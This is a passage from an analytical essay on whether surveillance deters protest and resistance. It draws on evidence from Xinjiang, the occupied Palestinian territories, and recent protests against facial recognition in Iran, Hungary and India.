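A year later, Chen told officials to leave "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled". Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes what this meant in practice. Police stations stood on street corners, officials took DNA samples and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65, and police stopped drivers and plugged their phones into scanners. At checkpoints, people showed an identity card or looked into a camera. Some checkpoints also had machines called data doors, which recorded identifying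 numbers from people's phones without their knowledge.

From October 2016, the government also watched people at home by requiring officials to stay regularly with Turkic Muslim families, under a programme called Becoming Family. Human Rights Watch says in *China's Bumbling Police State* that this needed 1.1 million officials for 13 million Muslims, or about one for every 12. By comparison, the Stasi had one informer for every 85 East Germans.

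Much of this information went into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police system that compared petrol buyers with registered car owners in the earlier example. The IJOP also flagged households that used unusual amounts of electricity, phones that had dropped off the network, and relatives of people who had got a new phone number. An official then had to visit, ask questions and report whether the police should investigate further. When a checkpoint identified someone on a list, the IJOP app could instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

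People could be sent to the camps without a court's approval. Grose writes in *The Patient Labor of Assimilation* that neighbourhood and village committees decided whom to send. Official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", which gave the committees little reason to be selective.

Many ordinary precautions were grounds for suspicion. The app listed 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp and software for hiding one's online activity, and officials could also report people who often avoided using their front door. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said an official phoned her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had had the phone number. Her mother then got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the SIM card and using it to call Aylin. Publicizing surveillance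 usually has the drawback of prompting people to evade it, but in Xinjiang trying to evade it could get them caught.

### How many people the authorities detained

The best-known estimate is that about one million people were detained at the peak. According to Grose, the researcher Adrian Zenz used leaked security documents indicating that 892,000 people from 68 counties were in detention in spring 2018. Zenz calculated a detention rate of 12.3 per cent in counties where most people weren't Han, and conservatively assumed 10 per cent for minorities across the region. Grose considers the estimate plausible but impossible to verify. Chinese police officers posted to Xinjiang have written online about severe overcrowding. One wrote that a detention centre built for 1,000 people held 3,695 people accused of endangering state security.

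The Chinese government calls the camps vocational training centres and denies the abuses. In December 2019 the chairman of the regional government said all the trainees had graduated. Officials closed most of the camps that year, but by then the courts were sending large numbers of people to prison. Official figures show 540,826 prosecutions in Xinjiang from 2017 to 2021. Chinese courts convict nearly everyone they try, and the average sentence in the available records for 2017 was more than nine years.

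It is harder to say how many of these people are still in prison. Thum (2025) estimated in *Eight Years On, China's Repression of the Uyghurs Remains Dire* that more than half a million Uyghurs and other Turkic people were in prisons or other detention. Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026) gives a figure of about 171,000 for 2026, meant as a minimum. It starts from lists showing that nearly 5 per cent of the people in several southern townships were in prison, applies that rate to the 9.2 million Uyghurs in southern Xinjiang, and subtracts everyone whose sentence should have ended. It leaves out the north and most people sentenced after 2018.

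If everyone prosecuted from 2017 to 2021 received sentences as long as those in the database, about 240,000 people would still be in prison in 2026. That estimate is crude because it includes ordinary criminals and assumes that prisons release people on time. The database has more reports of people coming home on schedule than of courts extending sentences, but too few of either to show what usually happens.

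A Financial Times investigation in May 2026 found that the authorities had space to hold around 627,000 prisoners without overcrowding, according to Campaign for Uyghurs' *New Research Exposes China's Evolving Uyghur Genocide Strategy*. The figure doesn't show how many of those places are full.

### After the camps

Surveillance has become less conspicuous since then. In Radio Free Asia's *China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention* (2025), Thum said that checkpoints and other highly disruptive controls seemed to have decreased, although this didn't cover digital surveillance that people can't see. The rate of new prison sentences also appears to have fallen nearly to that of other provinces. Human Rights Watch reported in August 2026 that mass surveillance and arbitrary detention continued.

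In *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended* (Foreign Policy, 2026), Zhang Yabo, a Han police officer who worked in Xinjiang until 2023, describes what partly replaced the camps. He says that in early 2023, village officials received quotas for detaining people for up to 15 days. They searched the previous decade for offences, such as missing a flag-raising ceremony or owning dumbbells, and kept conditions in detention harsh to frighten people. Such short detentions remove almost nobody from village life for long, so their main purpose must be deterrence. Much of the account depends on one witness, but the article also reports a parallel wave of detentions in Urumqi, the regional capital.

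The removal of checkpoints in Xinjiang is a poor test of whether fear outlasts visible surveillance, because the authorities carried out new detentions at the same time and kept hundreds of thousands of people in prison throughout.

### What people thought the authorities could see

Former residents told Human Rights Watch that they couldn't work out what was forbidden. One man, Nurmuhemmet, said people didn't know whether the apps and web pages on their phones counted as unlawful or terrorist. Many interviewees avoided saying anything substantial to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. After a checkpoint alarm went off on the way back from a water park, a former detainee stayed at home for weeks and stopped going to internet cafes with a friend. Human Rights Watch withheld the interviewees' ethnicity to protect them, so readers can't tell from their accounts whether Kazakhs saw the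 system differently from Uyghurs.

The anthropologist Darren Byler, who lived in Urumqi in 2014, has kept in touch with Uyghurs there. Writing in The China Project (2022), Byler quotes one who said, "we wear too many hats now, so we just have to stay home". She was referring to the tall hats that Mao's supporters forced on people they accused of political crimes, and Uyghurs now felt that they were permanently wearing ones marked "terrorist" and "separatist". She was describing how the authorities would treat Uyghurs who protested, and she assumed that the authorities would see them.

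People abroad feel this fear too. Some Uyghurs outside China have told the Xinjiang Victims Database that a relative has come home from prison but asked it to keep the news private, in case publicity brought consequences. One person encouraged the database's staff to post an entry, then six years later threatened them to make them delete it.

The surveillance had many gaps. *China's Bumbling Police State* describes incomplete data, incompatible software from different companies, and exhausted officials working from early morning until midnight to supply the system with data. A woman under house arrest said her minders photographed her doing various things around the house, went home, and later sent the pictures to their superiors as if they had taken them on different days. The IJOP seemed to run largely on simple if-then rules.

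Simple rules and bad data don't necessarily make people feel safer, because a crude system might flag someone for borrowing a car when a precise one would leave alone anyone who wasn't plotting against the government. The woman with the lazy minders knew where the surveillance failed, but she couldn't know whether it would fail again if she joined a protest.

People did resist in small ways, even at the height of the detentions. Grose quotes the diary of Shao Xiangli, an official who had to persuade villagers near the city of Atush to accept state-arranged jobs elsewhere. In March 2018 Shao complained that at least seven or eight villagers had come in a single day with excuses for refusing. Two months later, he and the village party secretary checked 454 people and found that very few could be counted as having taken such jobs. These villagers refused to an official's face, so they can't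 have expected to go unnoticed. They must have thought that the state would tolerate an excuse, or that the job would be worse than the punishment. According to Zhang, officials later put people in short-term detention if they repeatedly refused.

Prisoners have even less chance of avoiding notice, but some still defied the authorities. Ismayil Sidiq, a farmer serving ten years, prayed in secret, told off other Uyghur prisoners for informing on him and refused to write a report on his thoughts. In 2018 a court added 11 years to his sentence.

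### Why there has been so little protest

Few foreign journalists can work freely in Xinjiang, so small protests may have happened without anyone outside hearing of them, though a large one would be harder to hide. In July 2009 tens of thousands of Uyghurs marched in Urumqi after Han workers killed at least two Uyghur colleagues in southern China. Smith Finley (2022) writes in *Uyghur people are too terrorised to join in Covid protests* that the march turned into a riot and the authorities responded with disproportionate force. Byler writes that Urumqi had no more mass demonstrations until November 2022. Mass protests in the capital therefore stopped about seven years before Chen arrived, so the system Chen built can't explain why they stopped.

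The testimony makes it likely that belief in being seen has helped to keep people quiet since 2017. But the punishment may be so harsh that this belief hardly matters. In the model of Daymude and colleagues, someone who gains 1 by speaking out and faces a punishment of severity 10 will keep quiet if they think the chance of being punished is above 10 per cent. On those numbers, a Uyghur who thought the cameras would catch only one protester in five would still not march.

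Relatives may suffer as well. A former detainee quoted by Human Rights Watch (2022) described a threat of "punishment for the whole family". Another, Nur, said his family's identity cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since the police took him away. This may help explain why mass imprisonment hasn't led to earlier protests in Xinjiang, although political imprisonment seems to have done so in East Germany. Prisoners' families in Xinjiang have at least as much reason to be angry as those in East Germany did, but the police are already watching them, and they have other relatives to protect.

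Arbitrary detention weakens deterrence in one respect, because people gain less by obeying if the authorities may detain them anyway. If a quiet person has a 10 per cent chance of detention and a protester is certain to be detained, protesting adds 90 percentage points to the risk instead of 100, which is still a powerful deterrent. The deterrent is weaker for someone who feels they have already lost everything. Ehmet, a former camp detainee whom the police had forbidden to leave his home area, told them to kill him or put him in prison, and they eventually let him go.

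The detentions may also have removed the people who would have started protests, even if the authorities couldn't identify them. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, removing ten people at random shrinks the average protest to about eight people. Real crowds are less fragile, but a government that detains a tenth of a population will catch many potential organisers by accident. The Chinese government also targeted prominent people, whether or not they would have led protests. Courts sentenced the scholar Rahile Dawut to life in prison and the pop singer Ablajan Ayup to 11 years.

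Those who remain have fewer ways to organise. A Uyghur intellectual told Grose that neighbourhoods, mosques, shrines and bazaars link Uyghurs to one another. Zhang says that most mosques in his area are gone and that guards kept villagers out of one that was left. He also says every village had several informants (Turkistan Times, *Former Chinese Police Officer Exposes Endless Prison Cycle in East Turkestan*, 2026). Labour programmes and boarding schools separate families for months at a time. The IJOP also treated some relationships as suspicious in themselves, such as links to someone abroad or someone the police were watching closely, which gave people a reason to avoid one another.

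All of these changes happened to the same people within about two years, so nobody can say how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers would need places in Xinjiang where people felt equally watched but faced very different risks of detention, or the reverse. They would also have to measure what people believed. Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan suggests this would be difficult even with an anonymous survey, since reminding respondents of surveillance made some of them stop answering. Uyghurs in Xinjiang have far more to fear from answering honestly.

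### Urumqi, November 2022

The closest thing to such a comparison is between Uyghur and Han residents of Urumqi. On 24 November 2022 a fire killed at least ten people in a block of flats in a mostly Uyghur neighbourhood there. The city had been under a strict COVID-19 lockdown for more than three months, and emergency workers took about three hours to put the fire out. Many residents thought barricades had delayed the emergency workers and trapped the victims. Officials denied this and said that some residents' ability to rescue themselves had been "too weak".

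The next night, crowds marched through the city, some carrying Chinese flags and shouting "Open up". *China loosens some restrictions in Xinjiang after COVID-19 lockdown protests* (Wu and Kang, 2022) reports that a senior official promised protesters he would open low-risk areas, and that the city did so the following day. Protests then spread to other Chinese cities.

Most of the marchers appear to have been Han. Wu and Kang say this of the people visible in the videos, and they confirmed where two of the videos were filmed. Byler writes that Uyghurs were almost completely absent, and Smith Finley writes that Uyghur-majority cities stayed silent. Ethnicity is hard to judge from footage of people in thick winter jackets at night, and ChinaTalk notes that 75 per cent of Urumqi's population is Han. If Uyghurs had been just as willing to march, the crowd would probably still have been mostly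 Han, but about a quarter of it should have been from other groups, and none of these accounts suggests anything close to that.

A Uyghur woman in Urumqi told Wu and Kang that Han people knew they wouldn't be punished for speaking against the lockdown, whereas Uyghurs would go to prison or the camps. She overstated how safe Han residents were, since police anywhere in China may arrest protesters, but she had good reason to think the risks were very different. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Analysis Finds 1 in 26 Uyghurs Imprisoned* estimates that Xinjiang imprisons Uyghurs and other non-Han people at 47 times the rate for Han people in China as a whole. Many of the marchers also appeared to belong to the Bingtuan, a network of militarised farming settlements that the government relies on to control the region. Smith Finley describes the police response to the marchers as lenient,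 and notes a similar pattern in Lhasa a month earlier, when Han residents protested and Tibetans stayed away.

Suppose that a Han and a Uyghur resident would benefit equally from marching, and both are certain that the cameras will identify them. If only the Uyghur resident expects a punishment severe enough to outweigh the benefit, only the Han resident marches. The IJOP collected data on everyone in Xinjiang, and the marchers must have known that cameras covered the city. They marched anyway, which suggests that expecting to be seen doesn't deter people who think the authorities will punish them lightly.

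The comparison can't show that severity alone kept Uyghurs at home. Officials had lived in Uyghurs' homes, and detentions had taken away Uyghurs' relatives and possible leaders, but few Han families had experienced anything similar. Uyghurs may also have found it harder to get outside, since Smith Finley describes the lockdown rules as ethnically targeted.

Later events supported the woman's view of the danger. Witnesses cited in the Foreign Policy article say police in Urumqi detained young Uyghurs after the protests. Yashar Shohret, a Uyghur, joined a protest in Chengdu. He was out on bail after 21 days, but the police took him away again the following August, according to Xiao Li (2023) in *Yashar Shohret*. He served three years in prison.

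Some Uyghurs did protest over the fire, but away from the streets. Semafor describes online videos in which two girls criticised the authorities in Uyghur and a man wept silently into the camera. Crying had become a form of protest after reports that guards in the camps punished inmates for it. The woman who spoke to Wu and Kang had been shut in her flat since 8 August, with orders not to open even a window. When her neighbours opened theirs and began shouting "No more lockdowns!", she joined in. The police would have found it much harder to identify people shouting from their windows than people protesting in the street.

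## How does surveillance affect resistance under occupation?

Nobody can safely ask people in Xinjiang how surveillance has changed their politics, but researchers have asked Palestinians. Israel has occupied the West Bank and East Jerusalem since 1967. It watches the Palestinians there through checkpoints, cameras and intercepted phone calls, yet they have continued to protest, and some have taken up arms. Researchers can therefore study whether surveillance there reduces all resistance or only some kinds.

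### Checkpoints, faces and phone calls

Since the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in 2000, Israel has restricted movement with hundreds of checkpoints, road gates and earth mounds, and with a separation barrier of fences and walls about 700 kilometres long. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes how the authorities have added facial recognition to these restrictions. In Hebron, the Red Wolf system scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints and adds anyone it doesn't recognise to its records. Soldiers also photograph Palestinians with a phone app, Blue Wolf, which ranks military units by the number of pictures they take. According to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans, commanders told soldiers to register as many people as possible and to demonstrate the army's presence. The photographing was therefore meant to deter Palestinians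 as well as identify them.

In the Old City of East Jerusalem, a police system called Mabat 2000 connects at least 1,000 cameras and can recognise faces. Amnesty International's researchers estimated that they passed one or two cameras every five metres.

Palestinians can't tell who is listening to their phone calls. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* and The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence agency, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources. Unit 8200 could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. From 2022 it used Microsoft's cloud servers to store millions of ordinary people's calls, typically for about a month, so that officers could listen to the past calls of someone who had only just attracted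 their attention.

The Israeli army said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. In September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some of the services. Israel has also used other suppliers. Middle East Monitor's *Israeli army uploads 3.5M Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026) covers a November 2026 report.

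The Israeli army says it acts to counter terrorism and protect Israeli citizens. The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* reports that the army responded to Amnesty International's findings by saying it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations". Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, began expanding surveillance after a wave of stabbings in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services, so watching known suspects would not have stopped them. One officer said Sariel's answer was "tracking everyone, all the time". Several intelligence sources said the stored calls had prevented attacks and saved lives, but outsiders cannot check this. Amnesty International accepts that some Israeli policies may have had legitimate security aims, but argues that Israel applies them in a grossly disproportionate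 and discriminatory way and that other policies have no reasonable basis in security.

When a system tracks everyone, most of the people it flags are likely to be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the West Bank's three million Palestinians are planning attacks, and that a system flags 90 of them along with 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 30,000 people, of whom only one in 334 would be planning an attack. An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that almost nobody in the territories was now "clean" in the unit's records, and that colleagues who lacked a good reason to arrest someone looked there for an excuse. Palestinians who think they could be arrested this way have less to gain by staying out of politics, which weakens deterrence, as arbitrary detention does in Xinjiang.

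### Damascus Gate and Silwan

Neda told Amnesty International that she used to drink coffee most afternoons at Damascus Gate, an entrance to the Old City. In the year after the police crackdown of May 2021, she went three or four times and tried to act normal whenever a policeman walked past. A Palestinian journalist said there had been far fewer protests on the steps of the gate since Israeli forces put up a watchtower and checkpoint there in February 2018. Demonstrators knew the cameras would record their faces and the police could arrest them later. The exception was April and May 2021, when an uprising broke out there in full view of the tower.

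In Silwan, a neighbourhood just outside Jerusalem's Old City, young people have kept protesting against the forced removal of Palestinian families. Ariel Caine, a researcher who tracks surveillance there, estimates that the number of cameras in one part of Silwan rose from 60 in 2008 to 243 in 2022. Jawad Siyam, who runs a local information centre, said the police might make no arrests during a protest, then raid homes a few days later once they had identified people, and that this had made some people afraid to join, especially near an Israeli settlement. Friends had also become wary of visiting him, much as people in Britain avoided activists whom the police were watching.

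People in Silwan probably keep protesting because they may lose their homes if they don't, whereas people at Damascus Gate can more easily go elsewhere. In Daymude and colleagues' model, the Silwan protesters have more to gain from defiance, so deterring them takes a larger expected punishment. But Amnesty International collected testimony rather than counting protests, and it was already campaigning against facial recognition. The tower at Damascus Gate also brought more police, and the journalist said they sometimes ordered people into a cabin and beat them. Those officers may have reduced protests there as much as the cameras did.

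### A survey of 49 communities

Penić, Donnay and colleagues (2024) provide more systematic evidence in *How does the geography of surveillance affect collective action?* They used face-to-face interviews with 1,000 Palestinian adults in 49 communities across the West Bank and Jerusalem in late 2017, and measured how far each community was from the nearest permanent checkpoint, military base or section of the barrier. The average distance for Palestinian communities was only about 2.5 kilometres.

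Respondents rated several kinds of action from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Penić and colleagues classed negotiations with Israel, peaceful resistance and joint work with Israeli peace movements as cooperative action. They classed boycotting Israel and three kinds of armed resistance, including attacks on civilians, as confrontational action. Average support was 2.54 for cooperative action and 2.92 for confrontational action.

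Respondents also read short stories based on real testimony and imagined that each had happened to a neighbour. Some stories described Palestinian suffering and resistance. Others departed from the usual account of the conflict, for example by describing solidarity between Palestinians and Israelis or mistreatment of Palestinians by their own authorities. Respondents judged whether the neighbour would talk about what had happened and whether others would sympathise. Their answers measured what people thought they could say locally.

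The table shows how these answers changed with proximity to the infrastructure. Each figure is the change for a community roughly two kilometres (one standard deviation) closer. The changes are also measured in standard deviations, which here means the typical difference between communities.

| Answer | Change in closer communities |
|---|---|
| Support for cooperative action | −0.52 |
| Support for confrontational action | −0.04 (not significant) |
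| Acceptance of stories that cut across the conflict | −0.40 |
| Acceptance of stories of suffering and resistance | −0.48 |

Cooperative support fell by only about 0.09 points on the four-point scale. The fall looks large in the table because the table compares communities, and most disagreement was within communities. For confrontational action, the margin of error allows a change of up to about 0.07 points in either direction, so the survey rules out a large effect but not a small one.

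### Why neighbours matter

Penić and colleagues think the infrastructure weakens support for cooperation by changing what people feel able to say. A community under a visible outside threat presses its members to stay united, so someone who tells a story about a helpful Israeli, or criticises Palestinian leaders, may look disloyal. As fewer people tell such stories, those who favour working with Israelis hear less support for their view, and some give it up. This resembles preference falsification, except that people hide their views from their neighbours rather than from the state. In Poland, too, some people felt pressure to prove their loyalty to their friends.

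The infrastructure seems to discourage people from sharing both stories of suffering and resistance and stories that complicate the conflict. People support confrontation less where they share fewer of the first kind, but more where they share fewer of the second. These two effects roughly cancel out in the statistical model, which helps to explain why support for confrontation didn't change.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the fall in cooperative support. People answered the questions about stories and political action in the same interview, so their views on cooperation could have shaped what they thought neighbours would accept. The link between proximity and stories that cut across the conflict falls just short of statistical significance after controlling for whether a community is in Jerusalem.

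Israel might have built more infrastructure near communities that were already hostile to cooperation. To check, Penić and colleagues used opinion polls and records of attacks from before work on the barrier began in June 2002. The result for cooperative action held in this check, and also among the 769 people who had never moved from the community where they were born. Penić and colleagues say this rules out reverse causation, but that claim is too strong because the polls identified only which of 11 districts a person lived in, and the check covered the barrier but not the checkpoints and bases.

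Distance also measures more than surveillance. A family near the barrier may have lost farmland to it, and someone near a checkpoint may spend hours queuing. The analysis accounts for deaths from nearby violence and for personal humiliation at checkpoints, but it can't isolate the effect of being watched. The researchers also didn't measure how closely people thought Israel was watching them, so the survey can't test whether a belief in inescapable surveillance has the same effect.

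The survey also measured what people said they supported, which may differ from what they would do. If people living beside a military base were more afraid to tell an interviewer that they supported armed resistance, the survey would have understated their support. On average, though, respondents rated confrontational action above the middle of the scale, so many evidently felt able to endorse it.

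The study is a poor guide to unarmed mass protest, the kind of resistance most relevant to the strong claim. It counts peaceful resistance as cooperative, and three of its four confrontational items involve weapons. Penić and colleagues suggest future research on civil disobedience and disruption.

A study by Longo and colleagues, which Penić and colleagues summarise, found that surveillance did affect support for violence. In 2009 Israel eased controls at the Za'atara checkpoint but left a similar one at Wadi Nar unchanged. People living near Za'atara became less supportive of violence against Israel, while those near Wadi Nar became more supportive. Longo and colleagues attribute this to humiliation, which fits the Polish evidence that surveillance can cause anger. Easing a checkpoint may affect opinion more than living a few kilometres farther from one, because people notice the change.

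Together, these studies suggest that surveillance may change the kind of resistance people favour more than the amount. Suppose that 40 people in a village support only cooperation and 50 support only confrontation. If surveillance leads ten of those who support cooperation to give up on politics, total support for action falls from 90 to 80, but the share favouring confrontation rises from 56 to 63 per cent, although nobody has become more militant. An occupying power could then face slightly less opposition but have fewer people to negotiate with.

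### What the watchers believed before 7 October

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed Islamist organisation that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Guardian notes that Unit 8200's store of phone calls did not prevent the attack, although the system had at first focused on the West Bank.

Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, learned of Hamas's battle plan as early as 2018 but didn't consider it a realistic threat, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Israeli army's inquiry found that officers had a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas going back decades, as NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports. They thought that Hamas did not want a large war and was not preparing for one. According to Ynetnews, this view rested partly on confidence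 in deterrence, which Hamas encouraged through deception.

The inquiry also found that the army had relied too heavily "on intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone" (quoted in Dawn, 2025). Commanders saw no urgent threat and did not reinforce the troops along the border. Roni Numa, a retired general assigned to investigate the failures, likewise blames reliance on technology in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). In *50 years and one day* (2026), Michael Milshtein also blames groupthink and contempt for the enemy, and argues that Israel relied more on technology than on an understanding of Palestinian culture.

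Overestimating surveillance can therefore endanger the government that relies on it, too. A government that expects ample warning may keep too few troops in reserve. It may also mistake quiet for successful deterrence, even though an enemy preparing a surprise attack also has reason to stay quiet. Like the Stasi, the Israeli agencies had important facts but misread them.

Most of these findings come from organisations investigating themselves, and blaming sensors may be easier than blaming colleagues who ignored a warning. Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry in October 2026 (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*). The evidence of misjudgement is stronger than any evidence that the equipment detected too little, since Shin Bet had known of the plan for years. One disastrous failure also can't show how often the same surveillance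 prevented smaller attacks.

A civilian crowd could not have done what Hamas did. Hamas governed a territory where Israel had no permanent garrison, and it had weapons, money and a chain of command. Its leaders could order fighters into action, while protest organisers must persuade strangers, many of whom are waiting for others to go first. A small leadership can also keep a plan secret, but organisers of a mass demonstration have to send out invitations that the police can read too. Crowds also depend on officials being reluctant to fire on unarmed people, as they were in Leipzig, and soldiers facing an armed attack have no such reason to hold back. The war that followed Hamas's attack had killed more than 60,000 people in Gaza by August 2025, according to The Guardian. The newspaper's intelligence sources said that Unit 8200 had used phone calls it had stored to help choose bombing targets.

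## What happens when crowds defy facial recognition?

Unarmed protesters with no chain of command have also demonstrated under heavy surveillance in recent years, many of them knowing that they could be identified from camera footage. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of known faces, and police can run it on live or recorded video. If believing that surveillance is inescapable ended resistance everywhere, hardly anyone would risk being identified at a protest.

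### The panopticon bluff

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) suggest why crowds sometimes defy facial recognition. Governments and their suppliers describe AI surveillance as all-seeing, and people who believe this censor themselves even where nobody is watching. Rulers therefore get more obedience than their equipment could enforce. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the extra obedience a "dictator's dividend" and the pretence behind it the "panopticon bluff".

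Rulers run into trouble later, when they have mistaken feigned loyalty for support, as in Kuran's account, and the system fails in public. Once everybody knows about the failure, "fear can quickly turn to anger". Bentham expected something similar of prisoners who got away with a slight offence. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that a whole city can learn from a public failure at once. They want democracies and civil society groups to publicise such failures.

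They also cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The comparison is loose, because people in those experiments were choosing whose forecasts to use and could ignore the algorithm. A protester who learns that a camera misses one face in five is still at risk from officers who act on its matches.

It also matters how the system fails. Defiance looks safer if the system misses people who defied the government, whereas flagging people who did nothing makes obedience look less worthwhile but leaves marching as dangerous as before. One of the essay's main examples fits neither description. In 2022, officials in Henan province, China, reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. People had good reason to be angry about this abuse, but it also showed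 that officials could keep particular people away from a protest, so anyone who heard about it had more reason to believe in the state's reach.

### Iran's cameras and Iran's guns

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a young Kurdish woman, died in the custody of Iran's morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf. Protests followed for months, and security forces killed about 500 people. CIVICUS Lens' *Facial recognition* reports that the government announced it would use facial recognition, linked to its existing biometric database, to police women in public. The government then installed street cameras to catch women with uncovered hair.

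Many women kept going out without headscarves. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as the bluff failing in public, but large numbers of women were already defying the dress code before the cameras went up. The cameras' failure can at most have helped that defiance continue.

A larger test began on 28 December 2025, when merchants in Tehran closed their shops over inflation and the collapse of the currency. The UK Home Office's *Iran* (2026) brings together counts by two American research groups, the Institute for the Study of War and the Critical Threats Project. They recorded 31 protests on 31 December and 70 on 2 January. The number peaked on 8 January, and by then people had protested in all 31 provinces.

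Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions took part, which is hard to check. The research groups' update of 9 January lists 116 protests, only 20 of which had more than 1,000 participants. However, a single protest on the list could have been enormous, and the authorities had cut off the internet and telephones the day before, so the groups must have missed a lot.

Crowds in Iran protested despite the cameras, but gunfire stopped the protests within a week. Security forces did most of the killing on 8 and 9 January. *War likely to worsen repression in Iran* quotes UN investigators who say the forces used assault rifles and heavy machine guns. The research groups then recorded 60 protests on 10 January, 22 the next day, then 14, seven, and none on 14 January.

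The blackout exaggerates the fall in these counts, and it also made protests harder to organise. Checkpoints and tens of thousands of arrests must have discouraged people too. But the BBC judged that protesters were largely staying at home for fear of being shot or arrested, although several people at the Iraqi border told its reporters that demonstrations had continued into that week. An Iranian activist in Washington told ABC News that the severity of the crackdown had almost stopped the protests.

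Suppose that a million people had gone out and the security forces had killed 7,000 of them. Each person's risk of death would have been 0.7 per cent, the same as the risk of arrest in the earlier example of a Leipzig-sized crowd and 500 arrests. Many people would accept that chance of being arrested, but far fewer would accept it of being killed. Anyone who went back after the first night would also have expected a higher risk.

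Some dissent survived. People in Iranian cities chanted against the regime from their windows, and groups of young people gathered, shouted slogans and ran before the security forces arrived. The UN Special Rapporteur on Iran found that people feared reprisals for speaking to her more than they had before the protests, but she was now also hearing from people who had never been activists. Iran was at war by March, and in the war's first two months it executed nine people over the January protests, according to a UN count reported by Fox News.

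*Iran Records at Least 48 Protest Actions in October 2026* (Hakam, 2026) gives the best available sign of what happened later. Pensioners led these protests, which were mostly about economic hardship. The count comes from a website that sides with the opposition, so it may be too high. Even so, 48 protests in a month is less than half the number recorded in the single update of 9 January.

### How many people Iran's security forces killed

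Anastasopoulos and Lian say that the death toll in January "may have exceeded thirty thousand". Other figures are much lower, and the Home Office quotes several, including one from the opposition broadcaster Iran International. Euronews (2026) explains the source of the highest figure. Gulf News' *Death toll from Iran's crackdown on protests rises beyond 7,000, activists say* (2026) gives the count by the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-based group with a network of activists inside Iran.

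| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117 | Official forensic records |
| An unnamed Iranian official, 18 January | At least 5,000 | Deaths the authorities had verified |
| HRANA, February | 7,002 | Deaths confirmed by its network |
| Iran International, 13 January | At least 12,000 | Sources including the presidential office |
| A CBS News source, 13 January | 12,000 to 20,000 | Activists' tally of medical officials' reports |
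| Time and The Guardian, January | About 30,000 | Two senior health officials (Time) and unnamed sources (The Guardian) |

In January, the chair of the UN's fact-finding mission said that credible reports pointed to thousands of deaths (Iran International, 2026). The mission thought the number of protesters killed was "much higher" than the official figures. In September it concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity (The National, 2026). These findings make the government's figure very hard to believe, but they don't confirm a death toll of 30,000.

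HRANA's total is the best documented, and Gulf News notes that its counts were accurate in earlier unrest. Human Rights Activists in Iran's *US-based rights group says Iran death toll tops 7,000* adds that another 11,730 cases were under review. Even if all of them proved to be deaths, the total would be only about 18,700. Many probably won't, since pending cases fell by about 5,400 between 28 January and that February count, while confirmed deaths rose by only about 800. But HRANA can count only deaths that somebody reports, and many families are afraid to report them.

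A toll of at least 7,000 is therefore well supported. A toll of 30,000 is possible but rests on a few unnamed sources. The difference may not matter much for the effect on protest, since even the government's figure is about six times the number killed in the 2022 protests.

### Fines that never came in Budapest

In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that effectively banned Pride marches, supposedly to protect children. CIVICUS Lens reports that the law let the authorities use facial recognition to identify anyone who took part. Marchers faced fines, and organisers faced up to a year in prison.

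The Budapest march went ahead on 28 June, after the mayor declared it a city event to get round the ban. Organisers estimated the crowd at 100,000 to 200,000, several times larger than at any earlier Pride in the city. In July the police announced they would not fine the marchers, though they later questioned the mayor as a suspect. In October thousands marched in the southern city of Pécs, where the police had also banned a Pride event.

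The cameras may have worked perfectly. The government could probably have identified many thousands of marchers but chose not to punish them. An office handling 500 fines a day would have needed 200 days to fine 100,000 people, and an election was due the following spring. The maximum fine was also only about 500 euros, which some people would have been willing to pay. Others came because of the ban, to defend the right to assemble. The threat may have deterred cautious people, but it evidently attracted many more.

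### Students under the tower in Delhi

In May 2026, about 2.2 million Indian students took the national entrance test for medical schools. Protests began after the authorities found that someone had probably leaked the paper and the results were cancelled. Around the same time, the country's chief justice compared some jobless young people to cockroaches. A satirical "Cockroach Janta Party" appeared online and soon became a real movement.

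In June tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a traditional protest site in Delhi, to demand the education minister's resignation. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes a permanent surveillance tower in the middle of the site, drones overhead, and a police van that compared faces with police databases in real time. "I always felt watched," said William Tharien, a 19-year-old protester. He thought the police at metro stations wanted students to see them and be intimidated, but he still came to the protest regularly.

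The demonstrations lasted for weeks, although police used tear gas, pellet guns and electric shock devices. The violence peaked on 20 July, when students marched towards parliament. They were still at Jantar Mantar five days later, when *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that police had put four units at its entrances and exits.

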